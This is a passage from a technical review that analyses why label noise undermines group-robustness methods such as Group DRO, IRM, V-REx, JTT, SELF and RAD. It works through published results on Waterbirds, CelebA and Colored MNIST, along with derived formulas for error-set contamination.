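The true class is still the best guess for every image, and this holds at any noise rate below 50%, so a classifier trained on these groups with unlimited data would still be right. But for landbirds on land, the weighted labels favor the true class by only 53 to 47, and a real training set is too small for a classifier to learn such a slim majority reliably. Reweighting also helps the real minority images less than intended, because a waterbird on land now counts eight times as much as a typical landbird on land instead of 62 times.

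Group DRO has a further problem because a contaminated group keeps a high loss. Suppose a classifier recognizes every bird and assigns 90% probability to the true class, which is the ideal confidence at 10% noise. Its average loss is about 0.1 on the observed "landbirds on land" and 2.0 on the observed "waterbirds on land", where most labels are wrong. A second classifier that gives landbirds on land only about a 52% probability of being landbirds has a loss of about 0.65 in both groups. The second classifier therefore does much better on the worst-group objective, although it barely distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds.

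None of this happens if the groups are defined by the true classes. At 10% noise, the group "waterbirds on land" would then still contain 56 waterbirds, about six of them mislabeled, and weighting the groups equally would leave 10% of the labels wrong in each group. But anyone who knows a training image's true group also knows its true class, and could correct the label instead of reweighting the image. An experiment with noisy labels and clean groups therefore measures protection that would rarely be available in practice.

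A wrong class label doesn't make an environment annotation wrong. For example, an X-ray came from the same hospital whether or not the recorded diagnosis is correct.

### SpuCoMNIST: groups that follow the noisy labels

Joshi and colleagues tested Group DRO and group balancing with label noise in the first version of their benchmark, SpuCo. Their data set SpuCoMNIST sorts handwritten digits into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and gives each class its own background color, which appears in 99.5% of that class's training images. The color is very easy to learn because it fills the whole background. They trained LeNet, a small image network, from scratch.

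Worst-group accuracy, with the noise rates as printed:

| Printed noise rate | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 71.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 56.9% | 64.2% |

At the highest noise rate, ordinary training fails completely, so the annotations still help a great deal. Group DRO loses 18 points to noise, and group balancing loses 13. Group DRO's results vary by almost six points between runs at the highest rate, so the gap between the two methods is only suggestive.

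Joshi and colleagues' explanation shows that their groups follow the noisy labels. They write that a mislabeled image almost always comes from a majority group and ends up in a minority group of another class. Group DRO raises that minority group's weight, and the network starts to learn the digit's shape as a sign of the wrong class. To correct this, the algorithm has to put more weight on the majority group the image came from, which favors the color.

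The noise rates are in doubt. SpuCo's documentation lists the noise rate as a decimal number, so the table's 0.01% and 0.1% may be the fractions 0.01 and 0.1 (1% and 10%) with a percent sign added by mistake. If the training set uses all 60,000 MNIST training images, each minority group has about 15 of them. About three mislabeled images would join each group at a true rate of 0.1%, and about 300 would at 10%. With 300, a network trained on balanced groups would see majority images with each of the four wrong labels about as often as with the right one. Group balancing kept 95.1% average accuracy at the highest rate, which fits 0.1% better than 10%. Until someone reruns the experiment, we can tell the direction of noise's effect on these methods but not how much noise they can tolerate.

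The same experiment included SPARE, a method that doesn't use group annotations for training. SPARE briefly trains a network, which at that stage relies mostly on the shortcut, and then clusters the network's outputs within each class to find the groups. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 78.6% to 69.4%, so it did at least as well as the methods that had the annotations.

### Last-layer retraining with clean annotations

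Noise does much less damage in the last-layer retraining experiment by Stromberg and colleagues, where it affected only the class labels of the retraining images, not the network's features or the background and gender annotations. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten random draws of the noise, was:

| Noise rate | Waterbirds, upweighting | Waterbirds, downsampling | CelebA, upweighting | CelebA, downsampling |
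|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 83.1% |

On Waterbirds, the choice of retraining data explains much of this robustness. Bird type and background are uncorrelated in the roughly 600 retraining images, so landbirds on land don't far outnumber waterbirds on land. If waterbirds are about as common in these images as in the training set, mislabeled landbirds would make up 27% of the images labeled as waterbirds on land at 10% noise and 59% at 30%, compared with 87% and 96% in the training set. These shares would be the same on both backgrounds, so the noise would not make the background predictive of the label.

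Downsampling loses 14 points at 30% noise, twice as much as upweighting. Stromberg and colleagues cite a proof that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, so the difference must come from the small sample. The last layer has 2,048 inputs, more than enough to memorize 600 labels, and downsampling by true groups would leave only about 280 images. On CelebA, though, downsampling does no worse than upweighting at 30% noise.

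Stromberg and colleagues do not state whether they combined the clean annotations with the true classes or the noisy ones. The CelebA results suggest they used the true classes. The retraining images come from CelebA's validation set, which has roughly the same group proportions as the training set. At 30% noise, about 95% of the men labeled blond would not be blond, and balancing the groups by these noisy labels would give wrong labels 49% of the weight for non-blond men. A classifier retrained this way would be unlikely to reach 83% in every group. If they did use the true classes, the figures are an upper bound on what the two methods can do when only the background or gender annotation is reliable.

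### How IRM and V-REx use environments

Invariance methods compare environments instead of reweighting groups. They assume that a core feature predicts the label equally well in every environment, while a shortcut predicts it better in some than in others.

IRM, short for invariant risk minimization, comes from the 2019 paper that introduced Colored MNIST. A network computes a score φ for each image, called a logit, and turns it into the probability σ(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ)) of class 1. The practical version of IRM asks, for each environment, whether the loss there would change if all logits were multiplied by a common factor w slightly above or below 1. If it would, the classifier is too confident or too cautious for that environment. The objective is

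the sum over environments e of R(e) + λ × (dR(e)/dw at w = 1)²,

where R(e) is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Colored MNIST, for example, color matches 90% of the labels in one training environment and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses only color and is 85% confident is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, so it is penalized in both. When 25% of the labels are wrong, shape matches 75% of them in both environments, so a classifier that uses only shape can be 75% confident without being penalized. Without the penalty, color has the lower total loss, 0.85 against 1.12. With a penalty weight of λ = 100, no color-only classifier gets below about 1.38, so shape has the lower loss.

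V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) applies the same idea more directly by adding λ times the variance of the loss across environments to the total loss. In the example, predicting from color gives a loss of 0.34 in one environment and 0.51 in the other, while predicting from shape gives 0.56 in both.

Neither penalty was designed for label noise, but Qiao and Low show that both can also slow memorization. For IRM, they consider a single image with label y, which is 0 or 1. The gradient of the IRM objective is then the gradient of ordinary training multiplied by a coefficient:

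α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ × [σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − y].

If α is positive, IRM moves the prediction in the same direction as ordinary training. If α is negative, it moves the prediction away from the given label. For λ = 100, the formula gives these values:

| Probability assigned to the given label | α |
|---|---|
| 10% | 483 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 62% | −25 |
| 73% | −13 |
| 88% | 37 |

Suppose a network follows the core feature and assigns 10% probability to a mislabeled image's wrong label. Training raises this probability quickly, but just above 50% the coefficient turns negative and training pushes the probability back down. The coefficient becomes positive again at about 78%, so the penalty creates a barrier that the prediction has to cross. For a single image at λ = 100, the barrier is about 7.8 high, while memorizing the image from a 50% prediction lowers the ordinary loss by at most 0.69. With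 a weaker penalty, the barrier is lower and starts at a higher probability.

By this formula, correctly labeled images would get stuck at 50% too. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can cross the hill. The full objective supports this, because it squares the average over an environment rather than each image's own term, so correctly labeled and mislabeled images can cancel out. They cancel exactly for a classifier that uses the core feature with confidence 1 − η, where η is the noise rate. If the network starts to memorize wrong labels, more confidence would lower the training loss, so the penalty rises.

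In V-REx, the gradient for environment e has the coefficient 1 + 2λ(R(e) − R̄), up to a constant factor, where R(e) is the environment's loss and R̄ is the average loss across environments. With λ = 100, this coefficient is negative when an environment's loss is more than 0.005 below the average, and the gradient term then pushes that loss up. If the network memorizes images in one environment faster than in the others, training partly undoes the memorization.

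Neither penalty applies to a network that has memorized every label in every environment, because its loss is zero everywhere. The methods make that state harder to reach but don't rule it out. Group DRO has no such barrier, because memorization lowers the worst group's loss as well as any other group's. Qiao and Low expected Group DRO to slow memorization for a while, because it concentrates on one group at a time, but not to prevent it.

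### Colored MNIST: IRM resists noise and Group DRO only delays it

Qiao and Low tested these predictions in the Colored MNIST experiment described above. After 5,000 training steps, the methods compared as follows:

| | Test accuracy, 0% noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | Wrong labels reproduced, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 77.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | 97.3% | 84.5% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
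| V-REx | 96.7% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

The methods are tied with clean labels, so the advantage appears only under noise. The methods that memorize less at 25% noise also score higher. IRM's lead is large, but its accuracy at 25% noise has a standard error of nine points over three trials.

IRM may be even closer to perfect than the table shows. In the standard version of Colored MNIST, the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, so a flawless classifier would score 90% at 10% noise and 75% at 25%. No method in the experiment exceeds the corresponding limit at any noise rate. If this experiment also used noisy test labels, they account for about half of the 19 points that ordinary training loses at 10% noise.

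The algorithms in this experiment received only the two environments, not the four groups of class and color. Group DRO could therefore only shift weight to the environment where color is less reliable, and even there color matches the label it was generated from 80% of the time. If Qiao and Low generated color from the noisy label, color predicts that label better than shape does in both environments at 25% noise, so no weighting of the environments could have made shape the better predictor.

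Group DRO's performance also depends on when training stops. When Qiao and Low extended training at 25% noise from 5,000 to 20,000 steps, Group DRO memorized the noisy labels, as ordinary training did, and lost its earlier advantage. This agrees with an older finding by Sagawa and colleagues that Group DRO needs early stopping or other strong regularization even with clean labels. IRM and V-REx with strong penalties still did not memorize the noisy labels severely in the longer run.

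Only some methods that use environment annotations resist label noise. At 25% noise, CORAL, which matches the mean and variance of the features across environments, reached 37.2%, and Fish, which aligns their gradients, reached 37.7%, both slightly below ordinary training. Fishr, which penalizes differences in the variance of the gradients, reached 67.6%. The protection seems to come from particular penalties, not from the annotations themselves.

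Qiao and Low also chose each method's settings on a small validation set drawn from the test distribution, in which color usually points to the wrong class. This helped every method, and a real project may not have such a set.

### On photographs, no method clearly beats the baseline

Qiao and Low then ran the same methods on Waterbirds and CelebA with a pretrained ResNet-50. In one version of the experiment, each of the four groups served as an environment. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was:

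| | 0% noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced by group | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% |
| Group DRO | 84.9% | 61.9% | 47.7% |
| V-REx | 87.4% | 59.2% | 46.8% |
| IRM | 87.0% | 58.8% | 48.3% |

At 10% noise, Group DRO is half a point ahead of ordinary training, which is less than the standard error of either figure. The invariance methods are two to three points behind. At 25% noise, every method performs close to chance.

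The baseline already uses the group annotations to balance the groups, drawing equally many images from each environment at each step. The experiment therefore shows that Group DRO, IRM and V-REx gain nothing over balancing, not that annotations are useless. An invariance penalty also has little to compare when each environment holds one class of bird on one background.

The other version of the experiment is a fairer test of invariance. It uses the two subsets described earlier, one with twice as many minority images as the other. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, V-REx reached 66.6%, Group DRO 65.6%, ordinary training 64.6% and IRM 63.3%. The largest gain over ordinary training on any photographic data set was on CelebA, where V-REx reached 69.9% and ordinary training 65.4%. At 25% noise, V-REx did worse than ordinary training, with 50.0% against 55.0%.

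Qiao and Low offer three explanations for why the advantage on Colored MNIST disappears. One is that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less, which leaves less for IRM to prevent. Their measurements don't support this at 10% noise, where ordinary training reproduced 33.4% of the wrong labels on Waterbirds with four environments and 31.7% on Colored MNIST. The share was lower on Waterbirds only at 25% noise, at 58.4% against 74.5% on Colored MNIST. The effect of the penalties differed more between the two datasets. At 10% noise, IRM and V-REx roughly halved the share on Colored MNIST, to 16.6%, but left it at 30.4% and 35.3% on Waterbirds.

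Another explanation is that the shortcuts in photographs, such as gender when classifying hair color in CelebA, may not be much easier to learn than the core features. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.9% to 63.6% at 10% noise, three points more than worst-group accuracy did. This fits a general failure better than a shift toward relying on the background, so the data are compatible with this explanation, though nobody directly measured how hard the features are to learn.

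The third explanation, and the best supported, is that the two subsets are too similar for invariance methods to tell a shortcut from a core feature. On Colored MNIST, the correlation strength differs by ten points between environments. Qiao and Low put the difference below two points for the photographs, though by the group counts it is about three points for Waterbirds (96.6% and 93.4%) and about half a point for CelebA. At λ = 100, a classifier that used only the Waterbirds background would incur less than a third of the IRM penalty that a color-only classifier incurs on Colored MNIST. Label noise weakens the penalty further because it multiplies the difference between the environments by 1 − 2η and lowers the classifier's confidence. At 10% noise, the two effects together cut the penalty to about a quarter.

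### An oddity in the photograph results

The drop in accuracy in Qiao and Low's CelebA experiments with four environments is suspiciously large. The average accuracy of ordinary training fell to 67.2% at 10% noise and 52.3% at 25%, while in Oh and colleagues' CelebA experiments it was still 85.8% at 30% noise. At 10% noise, every method Qiao and Low tested fell to between 67.0% and 67.8%. The drop was smaller with two environments.

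A simple assumption reproduces this pattern. Suppose the test labels were also flipped, once for each environment, while the classifier stayed as accurate as with clean training labels. If a is its accuracy on clean data and k the number of environments, its measured accuracy would be 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2η)^k. The table compares this prediction with the average accuracy of ordinary training:

| | Environments | 0% noise | 10% noise, measured | 10% noise, predicted | 25% noise, measured | 25% noise, predicted |
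|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4 | 93.5% | 67.2% | 67.8% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| CelebA | 2 | 91.9% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 91.9% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 90.3% | 73.5% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.1% |

The prediction is within a point for CelebA but somewhat too high for Waterbirds, as one would expect if noisy training labels also hurt performance substantially on that much smaller data set. Qiao and Low describe adding noise only to the training environments, so repeated flips in the test labels would have to be a coding error. This explanation is a conjecture from the published numbers, and only a rerun could settle it.

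If the conjecture is right, most of the fall from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds comes from the test labels, and the experiment could hardly have detected a better method. With four environments and 10% noise, a true difference of five points between two methods would appear as two points. The results also call for caution because Qiao and Low tried only 20 settings per method, and they note that their Group DRO results with clean labels are well below those in earlier work. For CelebA with four environments, the ranking is uncertain because their main table and appendix list the same figures under different methods.

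In Qiao and Low's formal setup, each image gets its environment before its label flips, and the flip doesn't change the environment. The four groups in this experiment therefore followed the true classes, so wrong group assignments can't explain the drop.

Their results on new domains don't show the same oddity, and they also suggest that annotations offer little protection against wrong labels. In PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. With 25% label noise, ordinary training reached 74.5% accuracy, Group DRO 74.7%, V-REx 73.5% and IRM 71.0%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and needs no annotations, reached 75.2%.

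Later work on new domains also finds that label noise undermines methods of this kind. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to images from unfamiliar domains resembling mislabeled ones, both in their loss and in how similar their features are to those of other images. Environment annotations don't resolve this confusion.

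## Why do methods that concentrate on hard images fail under label noise?

Few real data sets have group annotations for every training image, so from 2020 onwards researchers built methods for guessing the groups. They first train a model, assuming that it will rely on the shortcut. The images it gets wrong should then be mostly minority images, so they give these images more weight in a second round of training. They usually still need group annotations for a small validation set to choose the method's settings.

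With clean labels, the best methods that concentrate on hard images exceed 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where ordinary training typically reaches between 60% and 70%. When 10% of the labels are wrong, one of these methods drops below 8%.

### How five methods select and retrain

Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains a first network briefly in the ordinary way. The training images that this network misclassifies form the error set. JTT adds many copies of the error set to the training data and trains a new network on the result. In experiments on Waterbirds, Oh and colleagues trained the first network for 50 passes through the data and added the error set 50 times, so each misclassified image counted 51 times as much as a correctly classified one.

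Learning from Failure (LfF), from 2020, trains two networks side by side instead of using a fixed error set. It pushes the first network towards whatever is easy to learn. If L₁ and L₂ are an image's losses in the first and second network, the second network trains on that image with weight L₁ / (L₁ + L₂). The weight is near zero for an image that is easy for the first network, and near one for an image that is hard only for the first network.

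The other three methods use last-layer retraining, which takes much less computation. SELF (2023) collects the retraining images that the original network misclassifies and keeps a set number with the highest loss. It then discards some so that the classes are equally large, and continues training the last layer on only the remaining images. This is the variant of SELF that Stromberg and colleagues tested under label noise.

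Automatic feature reweighting (AFR, 2023) retrains the last layer with a separate weight for each image, rather than dividing the images into those the original network got right and those it got wrong. The worse the original network does on an image, the more weight that image gets.

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) introduces RAD (regularized annotation of domains). RAD fits a linear classifier to the network's features with a strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, so the classifier can use only a few features, which should be the shortcut if the data contain one. RAD then refits the last layer on all the images, giving those that the penalized classifier got wrong several times the weight of the others.

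The type of penalty matters on CelebA, where penalizing the squared weights in the first step reduced worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4%. On Waterbirds, the type of penalty changed it by less than half a point. Bird and background are not correlated in the Waterbirds retraining images, so the first step has no shortcut to learn.

### What the error set contains

Suppose the first model is a pure shortcut classifier. Its error set then consists of the same images that such a classifier would have to memorize: the mislabeled majority images and the correctly labeled minority images. If m is the share of minority images in the data (1 − γ) and η the noise rate, the mislabeled fraction of the error set is

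η(1 − m) / [η(1 − m) + m(1 − η)].

This fraction reaches one half when η = m. The rarer the minority images are, the less noise it takes to swamp them. Waterbirds has m = 5%, and the expected numbers for its 4,795 training images are:

| Noise rate | Correctly labeled minority images in the error set | Mislabeled majority images in it | Mislabeled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0 | 0% |
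| 5% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 10% | 216 | 456 | 68% |
| 20% | 192 | 911 | 83% |
| 30% | 168 | 1,367 | 89% |

This is the contamination of annotated groups again, because the error set of a background classifier is the two observed minority groups combined.

The formula extends to real first models, which are not pure shortcut classifiers. If e is the share of images whose true class the first model gets wrong, and the noise is independent of these errors, the mislabeled fraction in a two-class problem is η(1 − e) / [η(1 − e) + e(1 − η)]. A pure shortcut classifier has e = m.

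On Waterbirds, SELF and RAD retrain on images from the validation set, where half the birds of each class are on the unusual background, so m = 5% does not apply to them. A pure background classifier would be wrong on half of these images, and only a fraction η of its error set would be mislabeled. But SELF takes its errors from a network that recognizes most birds. If that network identifies the bird correctly in 90% of the retraining images, half of its error set is mislabeled at 10% noise and 79% at 30% noise.

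### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Oh and colleagues tested JTT and LfF in 2022, Stromberg and colleagues tested SELF and RAD in 2024, and Jo and colleagues tested AFR in 2026. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, was:

| | Labels with noise | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | all training data | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| LfF | all training data | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
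| AFR | all training data | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| SELF | retraining data only | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD | retraining data only | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |

On CelebA it was:

| | Labels with noise | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | all training data | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| LfF | all training data | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| AFR | all training data | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
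| SELF | retraining data only | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| RAD | retraining data only | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 10% label noise on Waterbirds, JTT already does worse than ordinary training, which reached 64.8% in the same experiment. SELF does even worse, although its network was trained on clean labels and only the retraining images had noisy labels.

LfF looks robust on Waterbirds, but it had little advantage to lose there, since it was only two points better than ordinary training even with clean labels. On CelebA, it was 30 points better with clean labels, but that advantage disappeared at 10% noise. AFR declines more gradually than JTT or SELF. On CelebA it stays above the roughly 48% that ordinary training reached in Oh and colleagues' experiments, but on Waterbirds it drops to about the level of ordinary training or below.

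### When wrong labels outvote correct ones

A contaminated error set doesn't necessarily ruin the final classifier, because the full training data still contain more correct labels than wrong ones. The damage depends on how much extra weight the error set gets.

If the first model predicts an image's true class correctly, the image enters the error set only when its label is wrong. Among such images, each mislabeled one therefore counts w times, and each correctly labeled one counts once. The wrong labels have more total weight than the correct ones when wη > 1 − η, that is, when the noise rate η exceeds 1 / (1 + w). Above this rate, a classifier that fits the weighted data as well as possible will predict the wrong class for these images, however many of them there are.

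| Weight of an image in the error set | Noise rate at which wrong labels take over |
|---|---|
| 1 (no emphasis) | 50% |
| 5 (the lowest that RAD could use on Waterbirds and CelebA) | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 (the highest that RAD could use there) | 2% |
| 51 (JTT in Oh and colleagues' experiments) | 2% |
| Error set only (SELF) | any noise |

This explains why JTT can do worse than guessing. If its first network uses only the background, then in the final network's training data, birds on their usual background have mostly wrong labels and birds on the unusual background have almost only correct ones. The final network fits this data best by reversing the shortcut, labeling land scenes "waterbird" and water scenes "landbird". Such a classifier would get every minority image right and every majority image wrong, giving a worst-group accuracy of zero and an average accuracy of 5%.

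JTT comes close to this at high noise. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.5% with clean labels, 67.0% at 10% noise, 13.5% at 20% and 10.7% at 30%. Oh and colleagues also saw the reversal directly on artificial data with two features, 1,000 majority examples and five minority examples. When they gave random labels to 20% of the examples, JTT learned a decision boundary that fit the minority but not the majority.

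At 10% noise, JTT does better than the calculation predicts, possibly because Oh and colleagues kept the version of the network with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. That version may date from before the copied images dominated training. The first network may also have memorized some of the wrong labels, which would keep those images out of the error set.

The threshold fits RAD better, probably because RAD refits only a linear layer, which is much simpler than training a network. Stromberg and colleagues chose a weight of 5, 10, 25 or 50 for each noise level on both photographic data sets. By the threshold, even a weight of 5 fails above 17% noise, and RAD's worst-group accuracy collapses between 10% and 20% noise on both data sets.

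The zeros on CelebA would also make sense if RAD's first classifier predicts "not blond" for everyone, which is the best guess from gender alone. Every image labeled "blond" then enters the error set. At 20% noise and w = 5, the wrong labels among non-blond people have a total weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, against 0.8 for the correct ones. The final classifier would then predict "blond" for everyone and misclassify every non-blond person.

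If this explanation is right, RAD collapsed partly because of the range of weights tried in the experiment. Stromberg and colleagues chose the weight using validation images with clean labels. If the range had included 1, they could have selected it at high noise, which would have turned off the emphasis on hard images and left ordinary last-layer retraining. That might have worked fairly well on Waterbirds, because the retraining images already have balanced backgrounds. RAD would then have lost its advantage over simpler retraining, but not fallen to 20%.

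### Why SELF fails soonest

Stromberg and colleagues attribute SELF's failure partly to the fact that it favors images with the highest loss. A network trained on clean labels is most confident about typical images, so mislabeled typical images have the highest loss. If the network gives a landbird in a forest a 99% probability of being a landbird, the wrong label "waterbird" produces a loss of 4.6. If it gives a correctly labeled landbird on a lake only a 30% probability of being a landbird, the loss is 1.2, so ranking by loss puts the mislabeled image first.

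Oh and colleagues prove a general version of this for a linear model with many features that are each somewhat informative about the class. Among the fraction θ of examples with the highest loss, the mislabeled share is at least min(1, η/θ), minus a term that shrinks as the number of features grows. This bound rises as θ gets smaller. At 10% noise, almost all of the 5% of examples with the highest loss are mislabeled, compared with at least about half of the top 20%. The theorem applies to a model that predicts nearly every true class correctly, so it describes SELF's clean network better than a first model that relies on the shortcut.

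On Waterbirds, however, the ranking probably had little effect. SELF appears to have been tuned to keep 500 images. If the network is right on 90% of the images, the error set at 10% noise contains at most about 215, so SELF would keep the whole set before balancing the classes.

The larger problem is that SELF retrains on the error set alone. In a two-class problem, every label in this set is the opposite of the original network's prediction. If the labels are clean, the last layer can fit them by relying less on the background and more on the bird. This doesn't work for a mislabeled landbird in a forest, because both the bird and the background are typical of the other class. Reversing all of the network's predictions, however, fits every image in the error set, and SELF includes no correctly classified images on which the reversal would raise the loss.

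The results look like such a reversal. SELF's worst-group accuracy at 30% noise is 0.7%, which is what a network with 99.3% accuracy on its best group would get if its predictions were reversed. This is an inference, because Stromberg and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group.

SELF levels off near 60% on CelebA, where tuning seems to have selected a retraining set of only two images and a learning rate one tenth of that used on Waterbirds. Two mislabeled images can't change the last layer much in a short retraining run, so SELF loses the gain from retraining but keeps most of what the original network learned.

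### Why Colored MNIST is an exception

The same two methods lose little accuracy on Colored MNIST. RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% with clean labels to 88.8% at 30% noise, and SELF's fell from 92.0% to 90.6%. Stromberg and colleagues attribute this to the data set being easy.

The error set is no cleaner there. About 10% of the retraining images belong to the minority groups, so the error set of a classifier that used only color would be 50% mislabeled at 10% noise and 79% at 30%. The difference seems to come from the retraining. On this data set, RAD could use a weight of 1, which turns the emphasis off, or 3, which is safe up to 25% noise. SELF used the same small learning rate as on CelebA. Its accuracy doesn't fall steadily as noise rises (it is 88.1% at 20% noise), which is consistent with retraining hardly changing a network that was already good. The validation set is also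 larger, with 15,000 images compared with 1,199 for Waterbirds, which makes it harder for a linear layer to memorize individual wrong labels.

These results come from the version of Colored MNIST without built-in label noise. On the standard version, where 25% of the labels are wrong, JTT still reaches 67.3% worst-group accuracy in Jo and colleagues' comparison, while ordinary training reaches 3.4%. JTT had collapsed on Waterbirds at the same noise rate.

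The likely reason is that color in the standard version follows the noisy label, not the true class, so whether color and label agree does not depend on whether the label is correct. The error set of a color classifier is therefore 25% mislabeled, no more than the rest of the data. JTT's success on this benchmark is weak evidence that it would work on data in which the shortcut follows the true class. AFR does less well on this benchmark, with 53.5%.

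### One percent of random labels

In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods of this kind can do harm when there is nothing to correct. They gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own color, without exceptions, and then replaced 1% of the labels with random ones, which made about 0.9% of the labels wrong because a random label is sometimes correct. The test images came from the same distribution, so a classifier could safely use color.

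This is the extreme case of the error-set formula. There are no minority images, so m = 0, and every image in a color classifier's error set is mislabeled at any noise rate above zero.

Of the three existing methods tested, only LfF did much worse than ordinary training, reaching 63.9% test accuracy compared with 99.2%. Its accuracy peaked at the start of training, before the weights had shifted noticeably towards the supposed minority images, then collapsed within a few steps and never recovered. JTT reached 99.3%, and LDD, which trains on artificial combinations of different images' features, reached 99.1%.

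The weights can explain the difference between LfF and JTT. As LfF's first network learns the colors, the weights of correctly labeled images shrink towards zero, so there is no limit to how much more a mislabeled image can count than a correctly labeled one. In JTT, the number of copies made of each image in the error set fixes this ratio. The wrong labels are also spread over nine classes. Of the images that show a "3", about 99.1% have the right label and 0.1% have each of the wrong ones, so an image in the error set would have to count nearly 1,000 times before any wrong label outweighed the right one.

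JTT's result is therefore less reassuring for two-class problems, where every mislabeled image of a class gets the same wrong label. With JTT's weight of 51, wrong labels in a two-class problem outweigh correct ones at 2% noise. Duboudin and colleagues cite the estimated 3.3% label error rate in common test sets as a reason to avoid methods that depend on a few unusual images.

### Why a noise-robust first model doesn't help

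An obvious remedy is to train the first model so that wrong labels don't mislead it. Label-noise researchers have developed robust loss functions, which limit how much a single badly fitting image can influence training. When Stromberg and colleagues introduced RAD, they left wrong class labels to future work but were optimistic that a robust loss would solve the problem.

Noise-robust losses do help ordinary training on noisy labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments on CelebA with 30% label noise, generalized cross-entropy, a robust variant of the usual loss, raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0%. But worst-group accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 52.6%, because nothing in the loss discourages the network from using the shortcut.

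In a method that selects by errors, a robust first model works against the selection. It ignores the wrong labels and predicts the true class, so each mislabeled image that it classifies correctly counts as an error and enters the error set. The extended formula gives the mislabeled fraction at 10% noise for first models of different quality:

| True classes that the first model gets wrong | Mislabeled fraction of the error set |
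|---|---|
| 15% | 39% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0% | 100% |

The better the first model is, the worse its error set becomes. A perfect one would select every mislabeled image and nothing else.

Stromberg and colleagues tried the remedy in their later work on label noise. They trained RAD's first classifier with α-loss, a robust alternative to the usual loss. The classifier still selected the correctly labeled minority images at every noise rate, but the number of mislabeled majority images among its errors grew with the noise until they drowned out the rest. Worst-group accuracy was:

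| Noise rate | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.3% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 83.8% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| 15% | 58.1% | 80.7% |
| 20% | 46.5% | 47.2% |

On CelebA at 20% noise, the robust version of RAD scored 46.5%, which is better than the zero RAD scored with the usual loss but still about as bad as ordinary training. On Colored MNIST at the same noise rate, the robust version did much worse than the original, which scored 89.5%. Stromberg and colleagues don't say how strongly the robust version emphasized the error set, so the cause is unclear, but the result shows that this failure can also happen on Colored MNIST.

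A first model that memorizes the wrong labels is no better. Its predictions match those labels, so the mislabeled images stay out of the error set, but it can also memorize the minority images, which then drop out too. Oh and colleagues therefore select images by the model's uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the given label, while Stromberg and colleagues repair the labels before selecting images.

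## Can a model's uncertainty tell rare images from mislabeled ones?

A model's uncertainty about an image depends only on its own prediction, whereas the loss also depends on the given label. Two methods from 2022, DENEB and END, use uncertainty to look for minority images without consulting their labels. Label noise harms both much less than it harms methods that select the images a model misclassifies. However, both need a first model that hasn't fitted the wrong labels, which is hard to guarantee.

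### What low-loss filters delete

Filters for noisy labels discard images with high loss, or keep them without their labels. This works because a network learns patterns that many images share before it memorizes exceptions, but minority images are exceptions too, because they don't fit the shortcut.

Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong, and a filter removes every image that a background classifier gets wrong. This removes 456 mislabeled majority images and all 216 correctly labeled minority images, but keeps the 24 mislabeled minority images because their wrong labels match the background. The background then predicts all 4,123 remaining labels, so nothing in the filtered data favors the bird over the background as a predictor.

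Related harms appear outside the shortcut benchmarks. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) finds that training only on a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest loss, can make a model less fair to some demographic groups. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024), filters also discard too many images from classes that are hard to distinguish. The imbalance grows during training because the model keeps learning from the images it selected.

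*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proposes comparing losses only among images with the same given label. This helps when a whole class is hard to learn, but probably not when a shortcut works for only some of the images in a class. Among images labeled "waterbird", for example, forest scenes still have a higher loss than lake scenes.

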